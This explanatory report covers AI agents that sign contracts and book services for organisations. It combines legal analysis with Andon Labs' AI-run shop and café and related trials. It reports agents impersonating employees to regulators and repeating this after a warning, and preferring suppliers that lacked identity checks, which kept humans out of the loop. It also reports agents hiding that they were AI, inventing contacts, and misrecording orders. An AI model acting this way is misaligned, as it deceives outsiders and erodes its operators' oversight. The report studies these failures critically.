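# AI agents that book services and sign contracts for an organisation without human checks

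## What counts as a commitment to a third party

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, an email account and a payment card. Businesses, schools and public bodies can give an agent errands such as finding an internet provider, booking a repair or opening an account with a security company. When the agent completes one of these errands, the supplier that sells the service or sends the technician usually acts on it. The supplier keeps a morning free or starts a billing cycle, and expects the organisation to keep its side of the agreement.

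AI agents already arrange services and contracts for working businesses. Andon Labs, a company that experiments with AI agents, opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm in April 2026. *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026) reports that the shop's agent handles hiring and vendor relationships, and *Meet Mona* (Daily Sabah) reports that the café's agent set up contracts for electricity and internet. An order that takes an agent a few minutes can cost the organisation money for years, so it matters which of the agent's actions commit the organisation.

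### How software comes to act for an organisation

An agent is built around a large language model, which cannot order anything by itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by Australia's industry department, describes the software that turns a model into an agent. A component called the harness runs a loop. The model plans a step, the harness turns the plan into an action (a click, a line of typing, an email), and the result goes back to the model. Other software, called the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools and services. The harness can also contain checkpoints, where an action waits for a person's approval. If there is no checkpoint before the order button, the agent can place the order without waiting for approval.

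An agent also needs credentials, accounts and sometimes payment information, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The deploying organisation, which runs the agent and in whose name it acts, supplies all of these. An order with the organisation's name, email address and card number looks to the supplier like the organisation's own order.

In law, an agent is someone who can make contracts for another person, the principal. An AI agent is not a legal person, and *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes it under European law as a technical means of expressing someone else's will. The organisation, not the software, is a party to any contract that results.

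Rida distinguishes four levels of delegation. At the lowest, the software fills a shopping cart and a human approves the purchase. At the second, it carries out routine low-stakes tasks alone, such as renewing a subscription under a maximum price. At the third, it books, buys and sometimes signs contracts, under a delegation that outsiders can verify. At the fourth, it runs the whole process from comparing offers to forwarding the invoice. Problems start at the second level, where a human no longer checks the action before it reaches the supplier.

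### One sign-up from start to finish

In this invented example, a design studio is moving into a new office, and the manager asks the agent to get the office online before the first of the month. The agent searches for providers that serve the address, compares their prices and selects a plan at €45 a month for 24 months. It fills in the order form with the studio's registered name, company number, address and contact email. It ticks the box beside "I accept the terms and conditions", enters the studio's card number and picks an installation slot on Thursday between eight and noon. Then it clicks "Place order". A confirmation email arrives a minute later, and on Thursday a technician drives to the office.

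The studio could have walked away until that last click. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to find this moment exactly for *ClawBench*, which tests agents on 153 everyday tasks on live websites without really buying or booking anything. For each task, a human first completed the workflow and identified the final request from browser to server, which would commit the order or reservation. During the tests, their software blocked only that request. In a check over all 153 tasks, it caught the right request every time.

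A single message can therefore complete a sign-up, but not every sign-up works this way. Zhang and colleagues excluded workflows whose irreversible effects they could not contain by blocking one request, and some real purchases are like that. They also found that an agent able to fill in a form may still fail to submit it. For six of the eight models, many failed runs reached the final confirmation page and stopped there. The best model completed only 33.3% of the tasks, but the models date from early 2026, so the figure is a poor guide to later ones. It would be unwise to rely on agents stopping before they submit as a safeguard.

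### The contract behind the click

A contract forms when one side makes an offer and the other accepts it. Common-law systems also require each side to give something of value, which is rarely in doubt when a company buys a service. On a website, the order may accept the supplier's offer, or it may itself be an offer that the supplier accepts later. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent*, a law-firm article that its author prepared with generative AI, notes that a merchant may not accept until it ships or performs, even if the agent's platform already treats the deal as done. The studio's contract could therefore date from the click, the confirmation email or the technician's visit, depending on the provider's terms.

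The ticked box matters because it makes those terms part of the contract. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), another law firm's analysis, a click on "I Agree" or "Purchase" can work as an electronic signature in the United States if the customer had notice of the terms and assented to them. Enforcement also depends on the design of the page. Darrow, a legal-technology company, says roughly that courts almost always enforce terms that a customer had to click to accept, examine the layout closely when creating an account also means accepting terms behind a link, and rarely enforce terms that supposedly apply to anyone who merely uses the site. This is a vendor's summary, but the ranking is a reasonable first guide.

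The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute that predates language models and that 49 US states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to a record without a person's review. A contract can form through such a program even if nobody knew what it was doing. Proskauer says AI agents "arguably" fit the definition, and the hedge is fair. UETA removes an objection to electronic contracts but does not change the ordinary rules of contract. FBT Gibbons lists the questions that remain open when the purchase is separated from the human act: which terms apply, which act accepted them, when, and how much of the choice the agent made by itself.

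### The definition, and its neighbours

Here, a commitment is an act towards an outside party that leaves the organisation owing money, time, access or performance.

The computer science paper *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work on social commitments and defines a commitment more exactly, as a tuple ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. The debtor x owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless the release ρ applies. In the studio's case, x is the studio and y is the provider. One action α is paying €45 a month, the condition φ is that the line works, the time window δ is the 24 months, and the release ρ is whatever right to cancel the terms contain. The studio also owes the technician access to the building on Thursday morning, which is a second commitment.

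Tang and colleagues study promises that a chatbot makes on its own account. They exclude text that it only drafts for a user, because that text does not commit the chatbot to anything. Once an agent sends such text in the organisation's name, however, it may well commit the organisation, which would then be the debtor.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) summarises the philosophical view that a promise gives its recipient the authority to demand performance and the power to release the promisor. If the studio changes its mind, it can end its contract only with the provider's consent or under a cancellation right already in the terms.

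Three things look like commitments but are not. The simplest is a request for a quote. When the supplier gives a price, the studio owes nothing until it accepts.

An organisation can make a payment without taking on any further commitment. Buying a box of pens at a counter, for example, leaves nothing owing once the card payment clears. An organisation can also commit to much more than it pays at first. The studio's order commits it to €1,080 over two years, but the first charge might be €45, or nothing if the first month is free, so someone who checks only the card statement will miss most of what the studio has agreed to pay.

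An agent's internal actions, such as comparing plans, drafting an acceptance or moving money between budget lines, are not commitments to a third party, because no outsider can demand anything as a result. A draft acceptance can become a commitment only when the agent sends it outside the organisation.

The commitments that organisations make in the ordinary course of business fall into a handful of kinds.

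| Kind | Example | What the organisation owes | Usual way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off purchase | A router | The price | A return, if the terms allow one |
| Appointment | A repair visit | Someone to open the door; often a fee for a missed visit | Notice before a cut-off |
| Subscription | Monthly accounting software | A charge every period until somebody cancels | Cancelling before the next renewal |
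| Term contract (runs for a fixed period, with a charge or a bar on leaving early) | Two years of internet service | The charges for the whole period | Waiting, or paying to leave |
| Account opening | An account with a security company | Sometimes little at first; then whatever the account terms require | Closing the account |
| Hiring | A shop assistant | Wages, and notice before dismissal | Employment law and the contract |
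| Permit application | Outdoor seating | A fee, true statements, and compliance if the authority says yes | Withdrawal, often without a refund |

One task can create several commitments at once. The studio's agent opened an account, signed a term contract and made an appointment, all with a single click.

### Four questions about any commitment

*From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) argues that when an organisation's agent accepts an offer, the conversation alone does not show that the organisation has made an authorised commitment. Its example is an airline whose agent books hotel rooms for stranded passengers. The messages may contain a price, a compliance check and an instruction to proceed. Yet the check may cover an earlier version of the offer, the agent may have gone over its budget, and the hotel may not have set the rooms aside. The paper therefore calls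 for separate evidence of the accepted terms, the delegated authority and the reserved resources.

For an organisation that runs an agent it helps to divide the ground slightly differently, into four questions.

- Capability: do the agent's tools and credentials let it do this?
- Permission: has the deploying organisation allowed the agent to do it?
- Legal authority: does the agent have the power, in law, to bind the organisation to the contract?
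- Availability: will the people, premises, equipment and money that the commitment needs be there?

Permission and legal authority are the two concepts people most often confuse. Permission is a matter between the organisation and its agent. Legal authority also concerns the supplier, and it can exist without permission if the organisation led the supplier to reasonably believe that the agent had authority (apparent authority). *Governing the autonomous enterprise*, an article by the consultancy Thoughtworks, calls this gap perhaps the most underappreciated source of exposure for companies that deploy agents.

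Any one of the four can fail while the other three hold. The following cases are invented.

A legal advice clinic has allowed its agent to open an account with an alarm company and has confirmed to the company in writing that the agent's orders bind the clinic. The clinic also has a receptionist and the money for the alarm. But the sign-up page requires a code sent by text message to the director's phone, and the agent cannot read it. The agent therefore lacks the capability to open the account, and the clinic loses only a few days. Such obstacles are common enough that Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks with mandatory phone codes from their benchmark.

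A florist has told its agent never to sign anything longer than a month. It has also told its internet provider to treat orders from the shop's purchasing address as the shop's own. The agent uses that address to order a two-year internet line. The shop can afford the line and has someone in every day to meet the technician, so the only thing missing is permission. The provider did not know about the one-month limit and had good reason to rely on the order, so the florist very probably has a two-year contract that nobody there wanted.

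A housing charity has a standing agreement with a cleaning company under which an order counts only if the charity's treasurer signs it. The board forgets the clause and allows its agent to arrange extra cleaning, and the agent emails an order for Saturday. The charity has the money in its account and the caretaker will be waiting, but the order lacks legal authority, so the cleaning company can cite the clause and refuse the job.

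The last case is a dental practice whose agent is allowed to book equipment servicing and has the tools and full legal authority to do so. It books a visit for eight on a Wednesday, when the practice is closed. The contract is valid, so the practice owes a fee for the wasted visit. Tang and colleagues cite a standard result that an agent cannot directly commit another agent, which explains how this happens. The booking can oblige the practice to open even if no one has asked the person with the key to be there.

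### Hard cases

It is better to count a booking as a commitment from the start, even while the organisation can still cancel it. Suppose the agent books a technician's visit that the organisation can cancel free of charge until the day before. The supplier cannot hold the organisation to the visit before then, but if nobody cancels, the organisation will owe access, and later perhaps a fee. Calling the booking a mere option assumes that somebody will remember to cancel, and an agent that has moved on to other tasks may not.

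A free trial with a card on file has the same structure, but involves money instead of access. In the notation above, φ is "the trial ends and nobody has cancelled". The commitment exists from the first day, even though nothing has been charged yet. FBT Gibbons describes a worse variant, in which a shopping agent buys a good replacement product, but the merchant's terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription that the buyer never reviewed. A trial with no card on file and no renewal clause expires with no payment owing.

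The email "we would like to go ahead" is the hardest of the three because its meaning depends on what it answers. Sent in reply to a complete quote that is still open, it will usually read as acceptance. If the supplier had only given a price range, or had made its quote subject to a site survey, the same sentence is an expression of interest, or at most an offer that the supplier may accept. If the supplier changed the price on Tuesday and the agent replies on Wednesday to Monday's message, the two sides may not have agreed to the same thing. Eberhardt and Habiba want every acceptance to identify the exact version of the offer it answers. This would remove that doubt, but it would not show that the agent had permission to send the email or that anyone will be there when the supplier arrives.

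## What Andon Labs' agents signed up for

Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded Andon Labs in 2023 to find out how AI agents behave when they run real businesses. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, a copy of an Associated Press story, quotes the company as saying it gives its agents "real tools and real money". Andon Labs ran a trial with a vending machine business before opening the shop and the café. The agents in charge of them have bought stock, opened accounts, hired staff, applied for permits and, in one reported case, signed up for three years of electricity.

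### The shop in San Francisco

The shop, Andon Market, is at Union and Webster streets in Cow Hollow. Its agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to SFist (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, told Luna to create a shop using the corporate credit card, and set only two parameters: spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Backlund told ABC News, according to Good Morning America, that he and Petersson explained the job in a fairly simple prompt and then let things take their course. In a blog post quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company wrote that Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space.

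Neither parameter limits contract length or specifies who must be present when a supplier arrives. A two-year subscription at $50 a month would have fitted the budget easily.

Luna started with the brand and the stock, and searched the internet for candles, granola and books. It did not conclude that it needed people at the shop to open the doors every day until after goods had arrived. It then posted job listings and interviewed applicants on Google Meet for five to fifteen minutes each. RetailWire reports that it offered jobs to about half of them. Luna did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, and the reason it gave was that this fact would "likely deter good applicants".

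Two people took full-time jobs with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, so their wages do not depend on how well Luna runs the shop (Fortune, 2026). The company said, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." Luna described its powers more broadly in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post it wrote for the shop's website 13 days into the business. It said it could "technically" dismiss the staff, though it would not do so lightly.

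The fullest list of Luna's tools, in the same post, includes a bank account, procurement and inventory systems, email, the messaging service Slack, a phone system, the website, and control over hiring and shifts. According to the post, Luna had that week approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, changes to the staff's hours, and consignment deals, under which a shop sells an artist's work and passes on part of the price. No human approved any of these first. Luna referred other problems, such as a broken checkout tool, to people it called "the Board".

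This account deserves some caution because it is a language model's description of its own work. Luna wrote it in reply to sceptics on the forum Hacker News, one of whom had asked for logs that would separate human decisions from the agent's. The post gives examples instead of logs. The examples are also small, so they do not show whether Luna could have made a much larger purchase without asking anyone.

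An organisation that wants to know what it owes should not rely on such an account. It needs the contracts and confirmation emails themselves.

### An installation with nobody there

Luna also booked an early-morning internet installation without checking whether anyone could be at the shop, according to RetailWire, which drew on an NBC News report. It was an ordinary appointment, and the supplier had no reason to doubt it. Luna had the tools to book it, an internet line is an obvious purchase for a new shop, and nothing in RetailWire's account suggests that Luna broke an instruction. RetailWire does not report whether the installer came or whether anyone had to pay for a wasted visit.

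The shop's opening day went wrong in a similar way, because Luna had not scheduled any staff for it. Luna ran the rota as well as the opening, so the problem was not just that it couldn't see an outsider's calendar. It could have checked or changed the rota, but did neither in time.

Luna also tried to hire a painter from Afghanistan for a shop in California, and it wrongly told people that the shop sold tea. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also reports large unnecessary orders and further trouble with employees' schedules. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

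### The café in Stockholm

The café started on 18 April 2026 in the Vasastan district, according to Business Today (2026). Andon Labs had signed this lease too. The agent, Mona, ran at first on Google's Gemini model. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, said Mona was instructed to run the café at a profit, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details by itself, and ask for new tools if it needed them.

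From that prompt, Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff, and opened accounts with wholesalers for daily deliveries of bread and pastries. Human baristas make the coffee and receive their instructions on Slack, often outside working hours.

Some readers doubted that an agent had done all this. A commenter on Hacker News suspected that people might be posting the job adverts and collecting the applications, and only asking the AI for its opinion. But Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista at the café, told Nextgov/FCW for *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) that he had found the job on LinkedIn, in an advert whose first line said that an AI was hiring. About 30 people applied. His interview was a Zoom call with a voice at the other end. His account is hard to reconcile with the idea that humans did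 the hiring, though someone at Andon Labs may have been watching.

### Choosing suppliers by their identity checks

Mona's main obstacle was being unable to use BankID, the digital identity system that Swedish companies and authorities use to confirm who is signing. According to *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, a report from the Croatian news site tportal, Mona therefore chose partners for the café that did not ask for digital identification.

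| Errand | Was BankID needed? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | No | Mona signed a three-year contract with Vattenfall without comparing prices |
| Internet | No | Mona arranged it with the provider Bahnhof by email |
| Outdoor seating permit | No | Mona applied through the police's online service; the police returned its first application, and a later version succeeded |
| Business registration and tax filings | Yes | Mona asked people for help |

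The last row matters most for an organisation thinking about its own agent. When a supplier or authority insisted on BankID, a person at Andon Labs had to step in and had a chance to look at the document before anything happened. Mona could finish alone if nobody asked for BankID. An agent that prefers suppliers without an identity check will steer its commitments towards places where no human sees them. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to escape oversight. Mona was trying to get a café open, and those were the suppliers it could deal with by itself.

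The electricity contract is the longest commitment that either agent is reported to have made, but the evidence for it is limited. The Associated Press confirms that Mona set up an electricity contract but does not give its length. The three-year term and the supplier's name, Vattenfall, come from tportal, which does not give the price. Without the price, nobody can tell whether Mona got a bad deal. However, Mona chose Vattenfall for a reason unrelated to cost, and would have chosen it even if every other supplier in Sweden had been cheaper.

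The application for an outdoor seating permit needed a drawing of the space, so Mona generated a sketch, although it had never seen the street outside the café. A person with a tape measure could have made a usable drawing in an afternoon, and Mona could have asked for that help, as it did when it couldn't avoid using BankID.

### Emails in employees' names

In the most serious episode, Mona used the names of Andon Labs employees in emails to the authorities about the café's application for an alcohol licence. According to tportal, Mona had concluded that officials would take the requests more seriously if they seemed to come from real people. After a warning, it replied that it would not do this again, but it soon sent another message under a different employee's name.

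PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* also reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. The two accounts are consistent, but both outlets covered the same company's experiment and may well have relied on the same description of it, so the second adds little independent support to the first.

If the account is right, this was a different kind of failure from the missed installation and the unread price lists, where Mona and Luna acted badly within very wide instructions. Here the agent acknowledged a person's objection to a specific practice, then did the same thing again. Its written assurance did not limit what it could send afterwards. The emails also misled people outside the company. An official who received one would have believed that a named employee supported the application, and that employee might have had to answer for statements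 they had never read.

### Surplus orders and emergency emails

Mona's smaller purchases became the best-known part of the experiment. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' post on them. In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves, nine litres of coconut milk and industrial-sized bin bags.

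On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hanna Petersson attributes the surplus to the model's limited context window, which is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. Once the record of an old order falls outside that window, Mona has no record of it and may place the order again. That would explain some of the surplus, but not the eggs, because the lack of a stove was not old information.

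The explanation implies that agents can easily lose track of longer commitments. A duplicate order for napkins becomes obvious when the boxes arrive, but nothing similar reminds anyone of a contract's cancellation date 35 months away. The date will pass unnoticed unless the agent or somebody else keeps a list of contracts outside the model's context window.

When Mona did notice a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY", asking them to cancel or change the order. Whether or not a supplier agreed, someone there had to deal with the messages.

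By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two ran the place. Grzelczak found the earlier Mona relaxed, whereas the new one double-checked stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. Yet when Nextgov/FCW visited, there were no cinnamon buns because Mona had not ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable. One barista's impression and one bad day are too little evidence to compare the models, but they suggest that closer attention to stock had not fixed the ordering problem.

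### A delivery at five in the morning

The clearest failure to check availability in either business, also reported by Nextgov/FCW, was a delivery that Mona scheduled for 5 a.m. on a Sunday. The driver had no door code or key and no way to leave the boxes. Another time, Mona booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff.

The first booking required the café to let the driver in, and the second required it to be open and running for 150 guests, though the people who would have to run it did not know. The baristas use Slack, so the agent could have settled either question with a single message. Nextgov/FCW gives no date for either booking, so Gemini or GPT-5.5 could have made them.

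This resembles Luna's internet installation, even though Luna ran on a model from a third company, which counts against blaming the problem on one weak model. But two badly timed visits in two businesses are a small sample, and Andon Labs built the software around both agents, so the cause could as easily lie in that software's design as in the models.

The café had little human backup when Mona made mistakes like this. A woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby looks after the till and the technical side, but she rarely comes in because the trial is meant to have Mona manage without her. In practice, the baristas dealt with the mistakes. They could influence Mona on small matters. For example, when Grzelczak asked for a proper sandwich fridge, Mona looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate. It then agreed to stop having sandwiches made in advance after he pointed out that they spoiled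 before anyone bought them.

### What the café earned

In its first two weeks, the café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700. By the time of the Associated Press story in May, sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000. In June, a Nextgov/FCW reporter saw a screen on the café's wall showing that its balance had fallen from 300,000 kronor, about $28,000, to 18,486 kronor since 15 March, a loss of 93.8%. The two reports give different starting amounts, possibly because Andon Labs added money or because the reports counted different things.

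The Associated Press attributes much of the spending to one-time set-up costs. This is a more plausible explanation for the losses than the needless supplies that Landymore blames, since even 6,000 napkins do not cost thousands of dollars. Set-up costs do not explain the later results. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café was recording fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days Mona's token costs, the fees for the text that the model reads and writes, equalled or exceeded the day's revenue.

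The cash balance on the screen overstated the café's position because it deducted only money already spent. It would not have included future electricity bills under a contract that, if tportal reported the term correctly, runs into 2029.

### The office agent that hired a worker

Andon Labs had also let an agent hire somebody for a single job. *Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes Bengt, the company's office agent, which had a computer with full internet access, a phone and a camera. Someone asked Bengt to assemble a gym. It could not do this itself, so it searched online for a worker, and one arrived by the end of the week. Bengt phoned him with instructions, followed his progress through the camera, paid him and left a good review.

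This is the one case in which everything the commitment needed was in place. The job made this easier because it was a single visit to an office where Bengt had a camera. Bengt also called the worker beforehand to confirm the details. Payment ended the commitment, so the agent had nothing to lose track of a month later. Andon Labs says the pay was ten times the minimum wage.

Bengt did not tell the man that he was dealing with an AI or that it was watching him. When Andon Labs phoned him afterwards, he said he had already guessed, because the caller "sounded like a bot". He thought it was funny and had no complaints, but the company still counts both omissions as mistakes and says it will make sure Bengt discloses these facts next time. The man's reaction is a poor basis for a general rule, since the next person may mind a great deal about an undisclosed camera.

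### People who never agreed to take part

Willison finds the experiments interesting and the anecdotes amusing, but he objects when an AI manager wastes the time of people who have not opted in. Neither the police officer who had to reject Mona's sketch nor the suppliers who received the "EMERGENCY" emails had volunteered for a trial. Willison says that such experiments "steal time from people". He compares them with an earlier incident in which another experiment, AI Village, sent the programmer Rob Pike unsolicited emails of gratitude. Those emails were only unwanted, he argues, whereas Mona's suppliers had to fix mistakes. He wants operators to keep a human in the loop for every outgoing action that affects other people.

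Emrah Karakaya, who teaches industrial economics at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, raised a related worry with the Associated Press, asking who is to blame if a customer gets food poisoning. He thinks an organisation that puts an AI in charge without the right structures around it, and overlooks its mistakes, can harm people as well as its own business.

Andon Labs has given several reasons for its trials, though none is a direct reply to Willison. Backlund says the company wants to understand how models behave in situations it expects to become common. Hanna Petersson says the café is meant to bring out the ethical questions that arise when an AI employs people. In its post about the café, the company adds that it wants to show the public what AI can currently do and is not trying to replace Stockholm's café owners. Its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, *Andon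 Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage".

These are decent reasons for running realistic tests. If companies are going to hand purchasing to agents anyway, it is useful to learn early that an agent will choose an electricity supplier based on its login page. But they do not explain why a wholesaler or a police officer should bear part of the burden without being asked. Andon Labs guaranteed the wages of the shop's staff, so it plainly sees that an experiment can impose on people. Suppliers have less at stake than employees, but they also did not agree to as much.

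The disagreement is partly about how much information a human check would have lost. If a person had stopped the order for 120 eggs, the café's accounts would no longer measure how well Mona runs a café, and nobody would have seen how it dealt with the surplus. Stopping the sketch and the emails in employees' names would have lost much less, because the useful information was what Mona had decided to send. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark records the same kind of information without troubling anyone, by blocking an agent's final request before it reaches the website. Andon Labs could have held those messages back, recorded them and published them, and its readers would have learned nearly as much. Willison's argument is stronger for actions like these.

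## Confirming that people, premises and services are available

Luna booked the internet installation at Andon Market before asking whether anyone could be there. According to NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, AT&T was due to bring the router at 8 a.m. on a Sunday. The day before, Luna messaged Leah Stamm, its main human contact at Andon Labs, to ask whether she could come in and set it up. Luna could have checked her availability by sending the same message before booking.

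An availability check means confirming, before booking, that the people, premises, equipment and money a commitment needs will be there. Money is usually easy to confirm because the agent can read a bank balance, but for the rest it has to rely on other people or other sources of information.

| What the commitment needs | What to confirm | Who or what can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A person's time | Somebody will be there for the whole visit and knows what to do | That person |
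| Access to the premises | The door, the alarm and any locked room will be open at that hour | Whoever holds the keys |
| Equipment | The site has what the work requires, such as a socket near the router | Someone on site, or a recent photograph |
| The supplier's service | The supplier covers the address and has capacity that day | The supplier |
| The agent's own presence | Nothing in the arrangement requires the agent to turn up | The list of the agent's tools |

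The last row needs checking even though it looks obvious. Luna told an art vendor that it "would be happy to come by the studio to discuss". If the vendor had accepted, they would have set aside time for the visit and nobody would have come.

Each row needs to be confirmed separately, because a barista might agree to meet a delivery at five in the morning but have no key to the building.

### An empty calendar is not a yes

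An agent might guess that Stamm is free on Sunday because she works for the company and has never said otherwise. Her calendar would be better evidence, but an empty slot shows only that nobody has entered anything there. People rarely block out time for sleep, so an agent that searches calendars for gaps may favour the hours when people are least willing to work.

Only Stamm can say whether she will come, and she has agreed only to what the agent asked. Agreeing to sign for a parcel at eight does not commit her to spending the morning setting up a router. If AT&T moves the visit to Monday, the agent needs to get her agreement again.

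The agent should keep the actual reply from whoever confirms availability, because its own notes can be wrong. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo lost track of several orders and noted that it had obtained items when it had not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods only just arrived in time.

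### Deliveries that had not arrived

Andon Labs had seen agents mistake a planned delivery for a completed one more than a year before the shop opened. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, ordered stock from wholesalers by email and told a second software agent when to load the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final net worth, $2,217.93, compared with $844.05 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended at $476, below the starting balance.

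Many of the failed runs began when the agent assumed that goods were in storage on the morning of the delivery date a supplier had estimated by email. It ordered the machine loaded, but the goods could arrive later in the day, so the loading failed. A person would have waited for the email announcing the delivery or checked again in the afternoon. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the stock once, too early, and later threatened the supplier with legal action at one second's notice.

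In these breakdowns, the agents had the delivery email available but misunderstood what it confirmed. Hanna Petersson's explanation for the café's surplus stock, that old orders drop out of the model's context window, does not fit these cases well. Backlund and Petersson compared the day an agent's memory filled up with the day it stopped selling and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models.

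These models are now old. The current version, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, customers who demand refunds, and deliveries that come late or not at all, according to Epoch AI. It scores an agent by its final bank balance, averaged over five runs, and Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a variant where several agents compete. That figure is hard to compare with the $63,000 because of the competition. Readers also can't tell from a bank balance whether an agent checked its deliveries or just set good prices.

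### Project Vend's delivery promises

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes the first real-world trial, which came soon after the simulation. Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack, while Andon Labs' staff restocked it and secretly played the wholesaler.

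Claudius invented some of the people and arrangements that its promises depended on. Anthropic reports that Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who did not exist, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee pointed this out. It also told customers for a time to pay into an account it had made up. The next morning, it promised to deliver products in person. Anthropic does not know what triggered this behaviour and does not claim that such episodes will be common. When an agent is making a booking, an invented contact is worse than an unanswered message because the agent has no reason to keep looking for someone.

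For a second phase, the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave the agent a browser, customer records and a way to set itself reminders. In the first phase, Claudius had answered product requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. The company now instructed it to check both with its research tools before replying. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), prices and waits tended to increase but became more realistic, and requiring Claudius to follow procedures was among the most effective changes. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

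This is encouraging, but Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period and gives no figures for late deliveries before and after, so the result does not show how much the procedure achieved by itself. It still suggests that instructing an agent to look up the delivery time is worth trying, since the check takes a few seconds and, at worst, the customer is given a later date than they hoped for.

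### Whether agents ask when something is missing

In both vending trials, the agent could look up most of what it needed. But an agent may have to ask Stamm whether she is free on Sunday. Several tests from 2026 measure how often agents ask, though none involves a real technician's visit.

One simple test gives an agent an incomplete task and a tool for asking the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) did this with simulated office work, in 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the session's actions, and Claude's came 50% of the way through. An agent arranging an installation could easily have placed the order by then.

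Agents that always ask would be useless too, so *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was complete, and the other had a single defect that made it right to refuse or ask for clarification. Averaged over 17 models, agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the complete tasks but held back correctly on only 59.1% of the defective ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model behind Luna, held back correctly on 67.5% of the tasks with a missing detail, counting only those whose complete version it could do. The figure for GPT-5.5, which later ran the café, was 71.2%. The failures include cases where the agent stopped without explaining why, so not all of them would have led to a bad booking.

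The agents were no more careful when their actions would change something. They held back correctly on 58.5% of tasks that required a change and 61.8% of tasks that required only a report, a difference too small to matter much. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Luna likewise booked the router before writing to Stamm.

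*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to booking a visit. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing drivers and scheduling staff. An operator knows facts that the agent's records lack, for example that one driver must be back by ten. Depending on the model, 5–28% of the agents' first plans were impossible to carry out when they had every fact from the start, compared with 58–98% when they had to ask for the missing facts. The best of the four models, GPT-6.1 Sol, is recent, so the problem is not limited to old systems.

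Ask2Decide also measures whether a question is worth asking. For a hidden fact h, it computes the regret

Δ = min over plans x of max { loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true }.

The loss runs from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that nobody can carry out. Δ is the highest loss the safest plan can have if the agent doesn't find out about h. If the same plan is best either way, Δ is 0 and the agent doesn't need to ask.

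Suppose h is "Stamm can come on Sunday". Booking Sunday without asking has a loss of 0 if she can and 1 if she can't. Booking Monday, when the shop has staff anyway, has a loss of perhaps 0.1 if she could have come on Sunday, because the internet arrives a day later, and 0 if she couldn't. Monday is the safest plan, and Δ is 0.1, so an agent that cannot reach Stamm should book Monday.

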